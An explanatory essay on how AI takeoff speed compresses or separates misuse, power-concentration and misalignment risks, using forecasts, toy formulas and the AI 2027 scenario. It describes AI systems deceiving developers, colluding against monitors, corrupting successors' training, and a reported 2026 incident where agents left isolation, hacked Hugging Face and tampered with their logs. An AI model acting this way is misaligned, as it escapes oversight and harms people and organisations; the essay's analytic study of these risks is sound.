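# How takeoff speed compresses or separates the stages of AI risk

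## What takeoff speed, the three kinds of risk and a "stage" mean

Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways. Terrorists could use it to build a biological weapon. A handful of officials, generals or company heads could use it to carry out a coup. AI systems could also turn against the people who run them and take control. These dangers probably require different levels of AI ability. Talking a biologist through a difficult experiment takes less ability than running an army without soldiers, and beating every human institution at once may take more still. If so, how much time would pass between one danger becoming feasible and the next?

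The time between stages depends on how fast AI is improving when it reaches them. At the pace of the early 2020s, several years might separate the first AI that could help with a bioweapon from the first that could enable a coup, and governments could deal with one problem before turning to the other. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, it might make the same progress in months or weeks.

### Measuring a takeoff

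Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and "takeoff speed" to mean how long that period lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most of the current argument is about whether takeoff will last a few months or several years, and Bostrom's scale counts both as moderate.

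That argument is mostly about two scenarios. In a gradual takeoff, often called "slow" or "continuous", the process takes years or decades, and weaker but already powerful AI changes the world first. In a software-driven takeoff, AI improves AI software on existing chips, and years of progress may fit into months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that software could improve this fast because a better AI system can go back to work on AI research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

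The best-known test for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output, the total value of what the world economy produces, doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. The reasoning is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished thing, so somebody builds it earlier, and a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. Doubling in four years, which counts as slow here, means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the rate of recent decades.

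Statisticians already measure economic output, but using it to define takeoff speed can misclassify a takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may improve gradually for years while it remains too small a part of the economy to have much effect on total output. Suppose AI-driven production makes up a quarter of one percent of the world economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. After four years total output has risen by about 76 percent, which is less than a doubling, but in the fifth year it more than doubles. Christiano's test would label this takeoff fast, although the AI sector grew at a steady rate throughout. A catastrophe could also happen before the growth figures change at all, because neither a pathogen nor a coup needs a booming economy.

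Newer work instead measures the time between stated levels of AI ability. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimates how long AI takes to get from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to automating all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, use milestones in AI research itself. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Next comes a "superhuman AI researcher", which meets the same standard for the whole research job. The last is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

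For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power, and then how much AI help would speed them up. They estimate that humans would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a full AI researcher, leaving aside a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder already is one. They also estimate that AI help multiplies the pace of research by 5 at the start of this gap and by 25 at the end. With that speedup, the gap lasts about 0.3 years in their simulation, or a little under four months. Their median estimate for the whole stretch from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about one year.

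The AI Futures Project has since revised that forecast. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland put the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30 percent within one year and 60 percent within three. He therefore took seriously both a takeoff of months and one of several years.

Milestones are the better measure for timing dangers because they track what AI can do, regardless of how quickly the economy responds. But Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that their numbers rely heavily on intuitive judgement, and reaching a milestone in AI research doesn't show that AI is equally advanced in virology or military command.

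### What speed leaves open

A takeoff can be fast and still start late. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, uses "timelines" for how long it takes to reach an automated coder or AI researcher, and "takeoff" for the time from there to superintelligence. People constantly confuse the two in conversation. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* attributes the confusion to the term, and describes having long mistaken "slow takeoff" for a prediction about calendar time when the people using it mostly meant that progress would be smooth. Smooth progress may even reach superintelligence sooner, because AI would be contributing to AI development throughout.

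A commenter under that post supposes that superintelligence needs a training run of 10^34 operations and that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10^33. Both figures are enormous, so both systems arrive late. But they differ only by a factor of about three, and developers who can afford the smaller run could manage the larger one perhaps a year later. The takeoff in this example is smooth, short and far off. A short takeoff that begins in 2045 leaves as little time between the dangers as one that begins in 2027, though people have longer to prepare before it starts.

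The smoothness of progress is a separate question from its speed. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which maps the views of well-known participants in the debate, distinguishes whether AI ability jumps suddenly near the human level, whether AI speeds up its own improvement, and how fast the economy grows afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson expects no jump and no runaway self-improvement, but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. Christiano expects runaway self-improvement but no jump. Knowing that someone expects smooth progress therefore reveals little about how many months they expect between one danger and the next.

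The speed of a takeoff also doesn't determine how suddenly a catastrophe unfolds. In the widely read scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes, AI ability explodes in 2027, but misaligned AI might not move against humans until around 2030, when it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Conversely, AI systems could spread through banks, power grids and armed forces over fifteen years and then fail, or revolt, within a day.

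Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several timelines that people confuse: the time until AI reaches a given ability, until it has some effect in the physical world, and until it is visibly in charge. The point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, falls in between. The time until that point matters most for anyone planning a defence, because a defence that arrives later is useless, even if years go by before anyone notices a takeover.

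### Misuse, power concentration and misalignment

Several authors divide the risks in nearly the same way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, named "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" in an essay that Gizmodo covered in January 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks emerge as AI spreads through society, without anybody having to intend them. The paper lists power concentration among these, whereas Amodei's label describes something people do on purpose. The deliberate version suits a question about timing better, because a coup becomes feasible at some fairly definite level of AI ability, while a slow drift of wealth and influence towards a few companies has no such point.

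Misuse means people using AI to cause serious harm. The standard example is a small group that uses an AI model to design and produce a dangerous virus. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could remove bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might accomplish what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money. The attacker supplies the aim, the laboratory and the persistence, so the AI does not have to form its own plans or work unsupervised for months. This is the main reason to expect misuse early. However, access matters as much as ability. A company can refuse dangerous requests while its safeguards hold and the model stays on its own servers, but this no longer offers protection once anyone can download an equally capable model.

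Power concentration means a small group using AI to gain control that others can no longer check. Consider a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election. Today he needs soldiers to follow his orders, officials to process the paperwork and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems loyal to him did those jobs, he would no longer need their cooperation. Chan and colleagues argue that, in the longer run, automating key functions of the state could reduce how much human support anyone needs to seize or consolidate power. Replacing the cooperation of many people demands more of an AI system than helping with a virus does. The system has to be reliable across many kinds of work, somebody has to have trusted it with weapons or administration, and a few people must control it.

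Misalignment means AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Mild forms already exist. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The catastrophic form is an AI takeover, which requires systems able to win without human help. They would have to defeat people who were trying to switch them off, then keep the electricity and chip supply going. A commenter in the discussion of the word "slow" proposes the term "takeover capable AIs" for the first set of AI systems that could together take over the world if they wanted to. The term describes what the systems can do, not whether they would try, so a world could live for years with such systems without them ever attempting a takeover.

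These categories overlap, as Grey and Segerie stress. For instance, someone who tampers with a model's training commits misuse and may also create a misaligned system. But the typical cases require different things of AI, which is enough to analyze their timing separately.

### Thresholds, spacing and stages

A danger threshold is the level of AI ability at which a given kind of catastrophe first becomes feasible. The spacing between two dangers is the calendar time between crossing their thresholds. A stage is a period in which one kind of risk makes up most of the danger of catastrophe. Crossing a threshold adds a danger without removing earlier ones, so for one stage to give way to the next, defences must also reduce the earlier danger.

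The lead time of a defence, law or institution is the time from starting work on it to having it in place. Lead time and the spacing between dangers together determine whether a society can safely deal with the dangers one at a time.

The arithmetic is short. Take the pace of AI progress in some past period as the reference, and measure the distance between two thresholds in years of progress at that pace. Call this distance G. Let the pace multiplier, s, be how many times faster than the reference AI is now improving. Then

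spacing = G / s.

Suppose that AI able to carry out a coup lies three years of progress beyond AI able to help make a bioweapon, so G = 3. Suppose also that the main safeguard against coups is a law on who may command military AI, enforced by inspectors, and that setting up both takes two years. The government starts work on the law only when AI reaches the bioweapon threshold.

| Pace multiplier (s) | Time between the two thresholds | Position of the two-year defence |
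| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 months | Ready 12 months early |
| 2 | 18 months | 6 months late |
| 10 | 3.6 months | More than 20 months late |

For practical purposes, the stages are separate when the spacing between them exceeds the lead time. At the reference pace, the government can concentrate on bioweapons, see that problem arrive, and still finish its work on coups in time. At twice the pace, it has to begin work on coups while bioweapons are still a forecast, or accept a period without protection. The stages are no longer separate once the pace multiplier reaches G divided by the lead time, which here is 3/2, or 1.5. A plan that deals with the dangers one at a time can therefore fail even without an intelligence explosion.

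These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured the distance between the two thresholds, and the two-year law is invented. The multipliers are less arbitrary. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Chan and colleagues derive the tenfold figure for the period after AI research is fully automated, assuming no other bottleneck slows progress. A year of progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks.

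The formula also makes simplifications, each of which can change the result. The first is that it holds the multiplier constant. In a software-driven takeoff the multiplier would climb, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have it rising from 5 to 25, then 250, then 2,000 across their four milestones. When the multiplier changes, the spacing between thresholds is the sum of the times taken at each pace. If AI covers the first of the three years of progress at the reference pace, the second at twice that pace and the third at ten times, the crossing takes 12 + 6 + 1.2 = 19.2 months. Using the plain average of those multipliers, 4.3, would give only about eight months, because it doesn't account for how much of the time is spent in the slow stretches. So in an accelerating takeoff, later thresholds are closer together in time than earlier ones, even when equal amounts of progress separate them.

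The formula also puts every danger on a single scale of ability, but real systems are better at some tasks than others. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally. They also note that AI agents can test ideas about AI research quickly and cheaply, while biology may depend more on slow, noisy and costly experiments. The pace could therefore be ten times the reference in one field and barely above it in another. No single s would then describe the gap between a biological danger and a political one, and AI might even cross the two thresholds in the opposite order.

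Finally, the table keeps the lead time at two years however capable AI becomes, which is too pessimistic for some defences. Chan and colleagues suggest that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. If AI also makes the defensive work ten times faster, a two-year software project takes 2.4 months and fits within a 3.6-month gap between stages. The lead time and the gap then shrink by the same factor, so the stages stay as separate as they were at the reference pace.

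Vaccines are harder because, even if AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, the virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. If half of a two-year vaccine programme is research that AI accelerates tenfold, and the other half is production and delivery that it does not accelerate, the programme still takes 13.2 months, nearly four times the spacing.

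## The view that a gradual takeoff brings the risks one after another

Many people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect its dangers to arrive one after another. They reason that misuse requires the least independent action from AI, using AI to seize power requires more, and an AI takeover without human help requires the most. If AI improves gradually, it takes years to go from each level to the next, and each period gives people warnings and tools for the one that follows. Someone who holds this view can still consider every one of these dangers serious.

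### How much the AI has to do alone

How much an attacker needs from AI depends on the weapon. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses this in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). With chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, much of the difficulty is physical, because an attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. Barak thinks bioweapons may depend most on information, since many potential attackers could get the materials and equipment. An AI that only answers questions well might be enough to help them.

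Seizing power requires AI systems that work more reliably. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. People would still choose the targets and give the orders. In an AI takeover, no human would do either, so the AI systems would need their own aim, and they would have to hide it and cooperate against whoever was monitoring them.

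Differences in the reliability they require may push these levels further apart. Suppose a hacker's AI succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and a failed attempt does the hacker little harm. A coup that needs twenty steps to all succeed, each 95 percent reliable, works only 36 percent of the time, and its leaders may not get a second try. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) describes tests of AI agents that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which included consistency and coping with small changes in the environment, rose by only five or ten percentage points. If that pattern continues, AI will be useful to attackers well before anyone could trust it to run a government.

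### Why the levels might be years apart

AI has often taken years to get from roughly human ability at a task to far beyond it. Chess programs could play reasonably well against people in the mid-1960s, but took about four more decades to become far better than the best players. The same step took about eight years in Go, from 2009 to 2017, and about five in image recognition, from 2012. These tasks are too different to form a trend, and AI wasn't speeding up its own development in any of them. Some forecasters doubt that it will do so strongly enough to matter here. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

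Gradual improvement can still produce a sudden change in what people use. Suppose a company needs pictures of dogs identified with fewer than 10 percent errors, a task on which skilled people make about 5 percent. The best image recognition system of 2012 was not accurate enough. Within two or three years its successors were, and they were also faster and cheaper than people and could work without rest, so the company would have gone from having no reason to switch to having a strong one. Dangerous capabilities could cross a threshold in the same way. An AI might be of no real help to a terrorist one year and of great help the next, and still be many years from taking over the world. The argument that the risks come in sequence therefore depends on gradual progress between thresholds, even if each danger appears suddenly.

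### What people could learn between stages

In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems show alignment problems before any system is strong enough to take over. A company whose AI lies to customers loses business, so it will pay people to fix the lying even if nobody there worries about human extinction. Industry has far more researchers than the small community that does worry about extinction, and could end up doing most of the alignment work. Some alignment methods are obvious enough that companies would probably use simple versions anyway. A developer that relies on AI to answer questions will naturally try using it to check the next model's answers. It might also have two copies argue opposite sides so a human judge can spot mistakes.

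If takeoff is gradual, the useful research today is whatever industry will neglect, such as finding out where simple checking methods stop working. If takeoff is fast, the danger of AI takeover may never look much more obvious than it does now, so the people already worried about it would have to do most of the research themselves rather than rely on a large industry to finish it.

If AI stayed at about human level for several years, governments would find it much harder to dismiss the prospect of superintelligence. Researchers could use the AI systems to help with alignment, and could study when and why such systems turn against their developers while people still had a good chance of stopping them. Developers could also use human-level systems to guard more capable ones, or give them sensitive jobs that nobody would trust to a superintelligence. Human-level systems would carry some risk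 of their own, but an AI that is about as capable as its supervisors is easier to control than one that is far more capable.

How much a gradual takeoff helps depends on how people use the extra years. AI labour speeds up alignment research only if the systems make an honest effort and people can tell good work from bad, and both are open questions. A company under pressure from competitors might also use nearly all of that labour to make its next model more capable.

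### Whether misalignment would show its direction in advance

Barak gives a more specific reason to expect warnings. In the AI 2027 scenario, each AI system helps build the next, and a deceptive "Agent 4" ensures that its successor is even more misaligned. Barak replaces these separate models with a continuous process, Agent(t), whose misalignment changes over time according to some differential equation. The rate of change is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so misalignment should either grow or shrink as AI systems help make their successors, and people who measure it along the way should be able to see which.

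Barak does not specify the equation. The simplest candidate makes the change proportional to the current level m:

dm/dt = k × m.

Misalignment fades if k is negative, because each generation corrects some of the faults it inherited, and compounds if k is positive. Suppose misalignment doubles with every year of progress at the reference pace, and that a catastrophic level is eight times the lowest level that tests can detect. People then have three doublings between the first warning and the catastrophe, which take three years at the reference pace and 3.6 months at ten times that pace.

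However, the rate at which misalignment changes can switch sign, even if it is rarely zero. Misalignment might shrink for years as AI systems get better at following instructions, then grow once they become capable of long-term deception. Measurements from the first period would then be falsely reassuring about the second. Barak acknowledges that treating misalignment as a single number is a simplification, because it has several dimensions and one could worsen while the others improve.

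The case for warnings also rests on the kind of misalignment AI has now, which Barak calls "bounded". A model might follow the letter of an instruction and miss its point, or break common-sense rules to finish a task, but its failures are related to the task. It does not generally pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak thinks current systems are capable enough for this to be informative. His example is an OpenAI model that can evidently carry out long plans, since it refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages.

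If misalignment is bounded, developers can use AI to monitor AI. If each monitor has an even chance of noticing a failure and the monitors err independently, five monitors will catch about 97 percent of failures. Copies of one model probably miss some of the same failures, so the real figure would be lower, but extra monitors still help. If the monitors are secretly cooperating with the system they watch, adding more does not help. Barak does not claim that misalignment will stay bounded as AI improves, but he expects careful monitoring, including during training, to reveal whether it does.

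### Institutions between the stages

Warnings only help if someone can act on them. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that the main risk is that AI destabilises society, and perhaps brings down states, before superintelligence exists. AI that matched every human expert would be enough, because companies could copy it into billions of artificial workers. That would overwhelm the institutions people need to deal with later AI risks. On this account, if humanity mishandles superintelligence, it will probably be because it had already mishandled the weaker AI before it.

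The commentary bases its economics on the Solow model, a standard account of growth in which doubling both labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) doubles output. Copying software increases labour far faster than anyone can build factories, so capital becomes the constraint. In a common textbook version, output rises with the two-thirds power of labour when capital stays fixed. Ten times as many workers would then produce about 4.6 times as much, which would still be an enormous shock.

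The commentary nevertheless predicts thousands of years' worth of economic change within a couple of months. That is hard to reconcile with a capital constraint, since people and robots would still have to build the equipment. If construction stretched the change over several years, the takeoff would look more gradual and institutions would have longer to adjust. The commentary also leaves out the steps between rapid growth and state collapse. Its claim about the order of the stages is more plausible than its timetable. A government busy with mass unemployment and unrest will take longer to pass a law on military AI, so an early stage can delay defences against a later one.

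### Starting early to keep the takeoff slow

If a gradual takeoff is safer, developers might try to bring one about. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. The argument for starting the takeoff early is that it would then be more likely to be slow, although starting later would leave more time to prepare.

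Part of the reason is that developing AI before a compute overhang grows would avoid a sudden jump. An overhang builds up when the world has more chips than current AI methods can use well, so that a better method can spread across the spare hardware almost at once. Coordination might also be easier early on, while few companies are at the frontier and their leaders take the risks seriously. And time during a takeoff may be more useful than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can regulate in response to events, as they tend to do.

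As a rough example, suppose that better chips and better algorithms contribute equally to AI progress, and that developers pause AI research for six months while chip makers carry on. The new chips allow three months' worth of ordinary progress, which developers make soon after they resume. The pause therefore adds six months at today's level of AI and removes three months at a more advanced level. It is worthwhile unless a later month is more than twice as valuable as a present one, which proponents of starting early think may well be the case.

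The plan assumes that companies can influence takeoff speed, which may depend mostly on the technology. If returns to research effort are high, a company that hurried to use up the overhang would only reach a fast takeoff sooner. The part about coordination has also weakened. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan, notes that rivals, especially states, can match the best AI within months. An agreement among a handful of American companies would therefore cover much less of the field than Altman could have hoped in 2023.

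### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) presents an extreme version of this view. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organised workers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread at a similar pace because, although new methods can appear quickly, people then have to turn them into products and organisations have to learn how to use those products.

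The need for safety slows progress further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero could improve by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but the process took over two decades because nobody could let unsafe cars drive freely to collect that data. In this account, people remain in control throughout, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of their work.

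A separate misalignment stage might then never come. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or break traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control of something important. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is, just as better measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy, which can all result from people using AI that works as intended.

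Their 2026 essay points out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. Misuse can therefore keep up with AI ability, while the dangers of AI running companies and public services depend on the pace of adoption. This could separate the stages even if AI research accelerated. Suppose AI able to take over is three years of progress beyond AI able to assist a bioweapon attack, and that a takeover could succeed only after society had spent another 20 years putting AI in charge of important systems. If research went ten times faster, the three years would shrink to 3.6 months, but the 20 years of adoption would not change.

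That calculation fails if a takeover or a coup does not require widespread adoption of AI. A government could put AI directly into its armed forces while hospitals and law firms were still testing it, and a misaligned system might be able to escape from its developer's computers. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves military AI out of its analysis, a large omission for anyone concerned with coups. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, also rejects the broader argument. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control can be sufficient without alignment, and that risks should get low priority because they are speculative.

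Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. Their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027. In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that it would quickly transform everything else. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often last 10 to 15 years. He also thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned. In another interview that year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said that bottlenecks would spread AI's good and bad effects over decades. For misuse, the exception he and Kapoor made in May seems more convincing.

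The condition about self-improvement matters most for the timing of the dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have begun to test it. Their August 2026 essay, listed among their main essays in *At a glance*, found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. It drew on two case studies, which is limited evidence when AI is changing this quickly.

### Small steps without review

A gradual takeoff gives people many chances to stop, but they may not use them. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, began running, they checked whether it could destroy the Earth. Both cases had one obvious moment of danger and a strong reason to investigate it beforehand. If AI gets slightly better every month, no month stands out. Each release that causes no disaster makes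 the next one look safer, and a society that has come to depend on AI will be reluctant to scale it back.

Small risks also add up. A hundred steps that each carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe are together as risky as one leap with about a 9.5 percent chance. On Windows on Theory, Barak notes that governments responded quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and fears that AI may be more like climate change, with a danger that is diffuse and politically contested until it suddenly becomes acute.

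Supporters of gradual progress reply that small steps lower each risk. Engineers can reason more easily about a system that differs little from the previous one, and outsiders have time to notice a dangerous project and intervene. Self-driving cars are an encouraging case. *AI as Normal Technology* recounts that Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety.

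But the same essay contrasts cars with social media, where regulators were slow to act and researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendation algorithms have done. A car crash is easy to trace to the car. An AI-assisted attack might be traceable too, and could lead to swift action against misuse. A gradual transfer of power to a few people would be much harder to trace to any one system, so the reply is weaker for that risk.

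### Early systems that mislead

People might also learn the wrong lessons from weaker AI. Companies often train models on human approval, which rewards a model for seeming to behave well. They fix the faults that customers notice, and may leave or even encourage faults that customers cannot see. By the time AI becomes dangerous, it could look better behaved than ever. The fixes also might not carry over to stronger systems. A self-driving car may drive well after a thousand ad hoc corrections, but a correction that helps it notice street signs would not help an AI that manages a power grid.

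Even honest evidence from weak AI systems is limited, because those systems could not have taken over. People can survive being wrong about an AI's intentions before it is capable of taking over, but they may not survive the same mistake afterwards. At some point, they have to rely on what they learned from the weaker systems. Critics of the gradual view argue that spreading the transition over ten years does not remove this first critical test.

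The usual answer is that heavy everyday use exposes much misbehaviour, and that concrete examples persuade people who ignored abstract warnings. Developers can also look for deception directly. *AI as Normal Technology* treats deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage, because they can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Barak's proposal to monitor models throughout training is meant to catch scheming while the models are still bad at it.

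A gradual takeoff also means that developers would have to generalise only from AI that is nearly able to take over to AI that barely can. After a sudden jump, they might have experience only with much weaker systems. But even in a gradual takeoff, they would still need evidence about the particular danger they face. Five years of stopping bioweapon attacks would teach governments a lot about screening DNA orders but almost nothing about whether an AI system is hiding its aims.

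## The view that a software-driven takeoff brings them together

The case for separate stages assumes that years pass between one danger and the next. In a software-driven takeoff, AI systems would do the research that leads from each danger threshold to the next, and might finish it in months. Speed could also weaken the defences against all three dangers at once, because most of them rely on people, who would not work any faster.

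### How AI research could feed on itself

If an AI company builds a system that does research as well as its human experts and costs about as much to run as today's models, it can expand its research staff by running more copies on chips it already has. Language models read and write word fragments called tokens. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 to do a day's worth of human research, which gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times lower or higher, but leading companies now employ only thousands.

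These copies look for better algorithms, training data and code. Some discoveries make the next model more capable, while others let the company run more copies on the same chips. Both enlarge the automated workforce, which then works on the model after that. Chan and colleagues calculate that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

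A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, automation produces a burst of progress that then fades. Most estimates of the returns to research effort, r, are high enough for progress to accelerate, but they have wide margins of error.

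### Three loops, and who would control each

AI could also take over designing and making chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and mine the raw materials.

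Forethought, a research group, expects AI to automate software work first, then chip research, then factory building. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on know-how that engineers pass on to apprentices. Building factories requires advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

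Earlier loops would keep running as later ones started, so there are three likely combinations. The table gives their potential in "effective compute", which counts a doubling of software efficiency as equal to a doubling of chips. Forethought calls the probabilities very rough, and they leave out regulation and war.

| Loops driving progress | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
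| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, probably in the US and possibly a single company |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | 75% | 10^18 | The same owners, with some influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| All three | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10^23, using energy captured on Earth | A much wider group, including countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

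The fastest route also needs the fewest people to cooperate. A company relying on the software loop needs little from outsiders beyond electricity. Suppliers and foreign governments can slow things down by refusing to help once progress depends on new factories. The conditions that put the dangers close together in time would therefore also make it easier for a small group to gain control. But wider participation has its own risks. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries may be better at expanding industry quickly.

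A software-driven takeoff might also stop early. In what Forethought calls the "bumpy" scenario, rapid progress stalls after a roughly thousandfold gain in effective compute, and slower chip improvements take over. Forethought equates that gain with about one jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Only the dangers whose thresholds lay within that jump would arrive together. For example, AI might become able to support a bioweapon attack and a coup in the same few months, but still need years to become capable of taking over by itself.

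In the "rapid" scenario, software gains of a millionfold or more come within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. Forethought's theoretical upper limit on the pace of progress is about 100 times the recent pace. At that speed, two thresholds that would otherwise be three years apart would be about 11 days apart.

### How speed weakens the defences

Speed makes misuse worse wherever an attack can move faster than its defenders. Vaccines are the clearest case because people have to make them and give them out, but computer security has slow steps too, even if AI speeds up both attack and defence. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in hospital software and writes a repair within an hour, but the hospital takes a month to test and install it. If attackers need two months to exploit the flaw, the hospital is safe. If AI lets them do it in a day, the hospital is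 exposed for 29 days, even though it is no slower than before. Laws have the same problem, since a tenfold speedup in AI research does not make a legislature sit ten times as often.

Misalignment becomes harder to catch because people stop doing the research. They have fewer chances to notice a problem, and in time may lose the expertise to recognise one. A misaligned system could also corrupt its successor's training, so that one missed failure affects every later model. Chan and colleagues give an example of AI agents evading supervision in 2026. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

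OpenAI published an account of this incident in July 2026, and outside investigators reported on it in August. A one-month delay is tolerable when models change little in that time. At fifty times the ordinary pace, a month would bring about four years of progress, so the investigators would be reporting on systems the company had already replaced.

The balance of power shifts for a similar reason. If progress runs at ten times the ordinary pace, a rival three months behind the leading developer lacks what would ordinarily be two and a half years of progress, which could be enough to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues suggest this might happen in cyberwarfare, for example, and warn that rivals who see it coming may threaten or attack first. Inside the leading country, whoever has private access to the newest system could use it against a legislature or court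 without access.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

The most detailed story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5, with a Chinese company, DeepCent, close behind. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were later, and thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Lifland, one of the co-authors, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

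The table lists the story's main episodes. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the last two rows come from different endings.

| Date in the story | Episode | Danger | Months since the previous episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help with a bioweapon | Misuse | – |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself, if it wanted to | Misalignment (ability only) | 13 to 15 |
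| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Struggle for control | 1 |
| July 2027 | In a test, Agent-3-mini gives amateurs effective instructions for a bioweapon | Misuse | 5 |
| August 2027 | The White House makes plans to seize trailing companies' data centres and to attack China's | Struggle for control | 1 |
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them | Misalignment | 1 |
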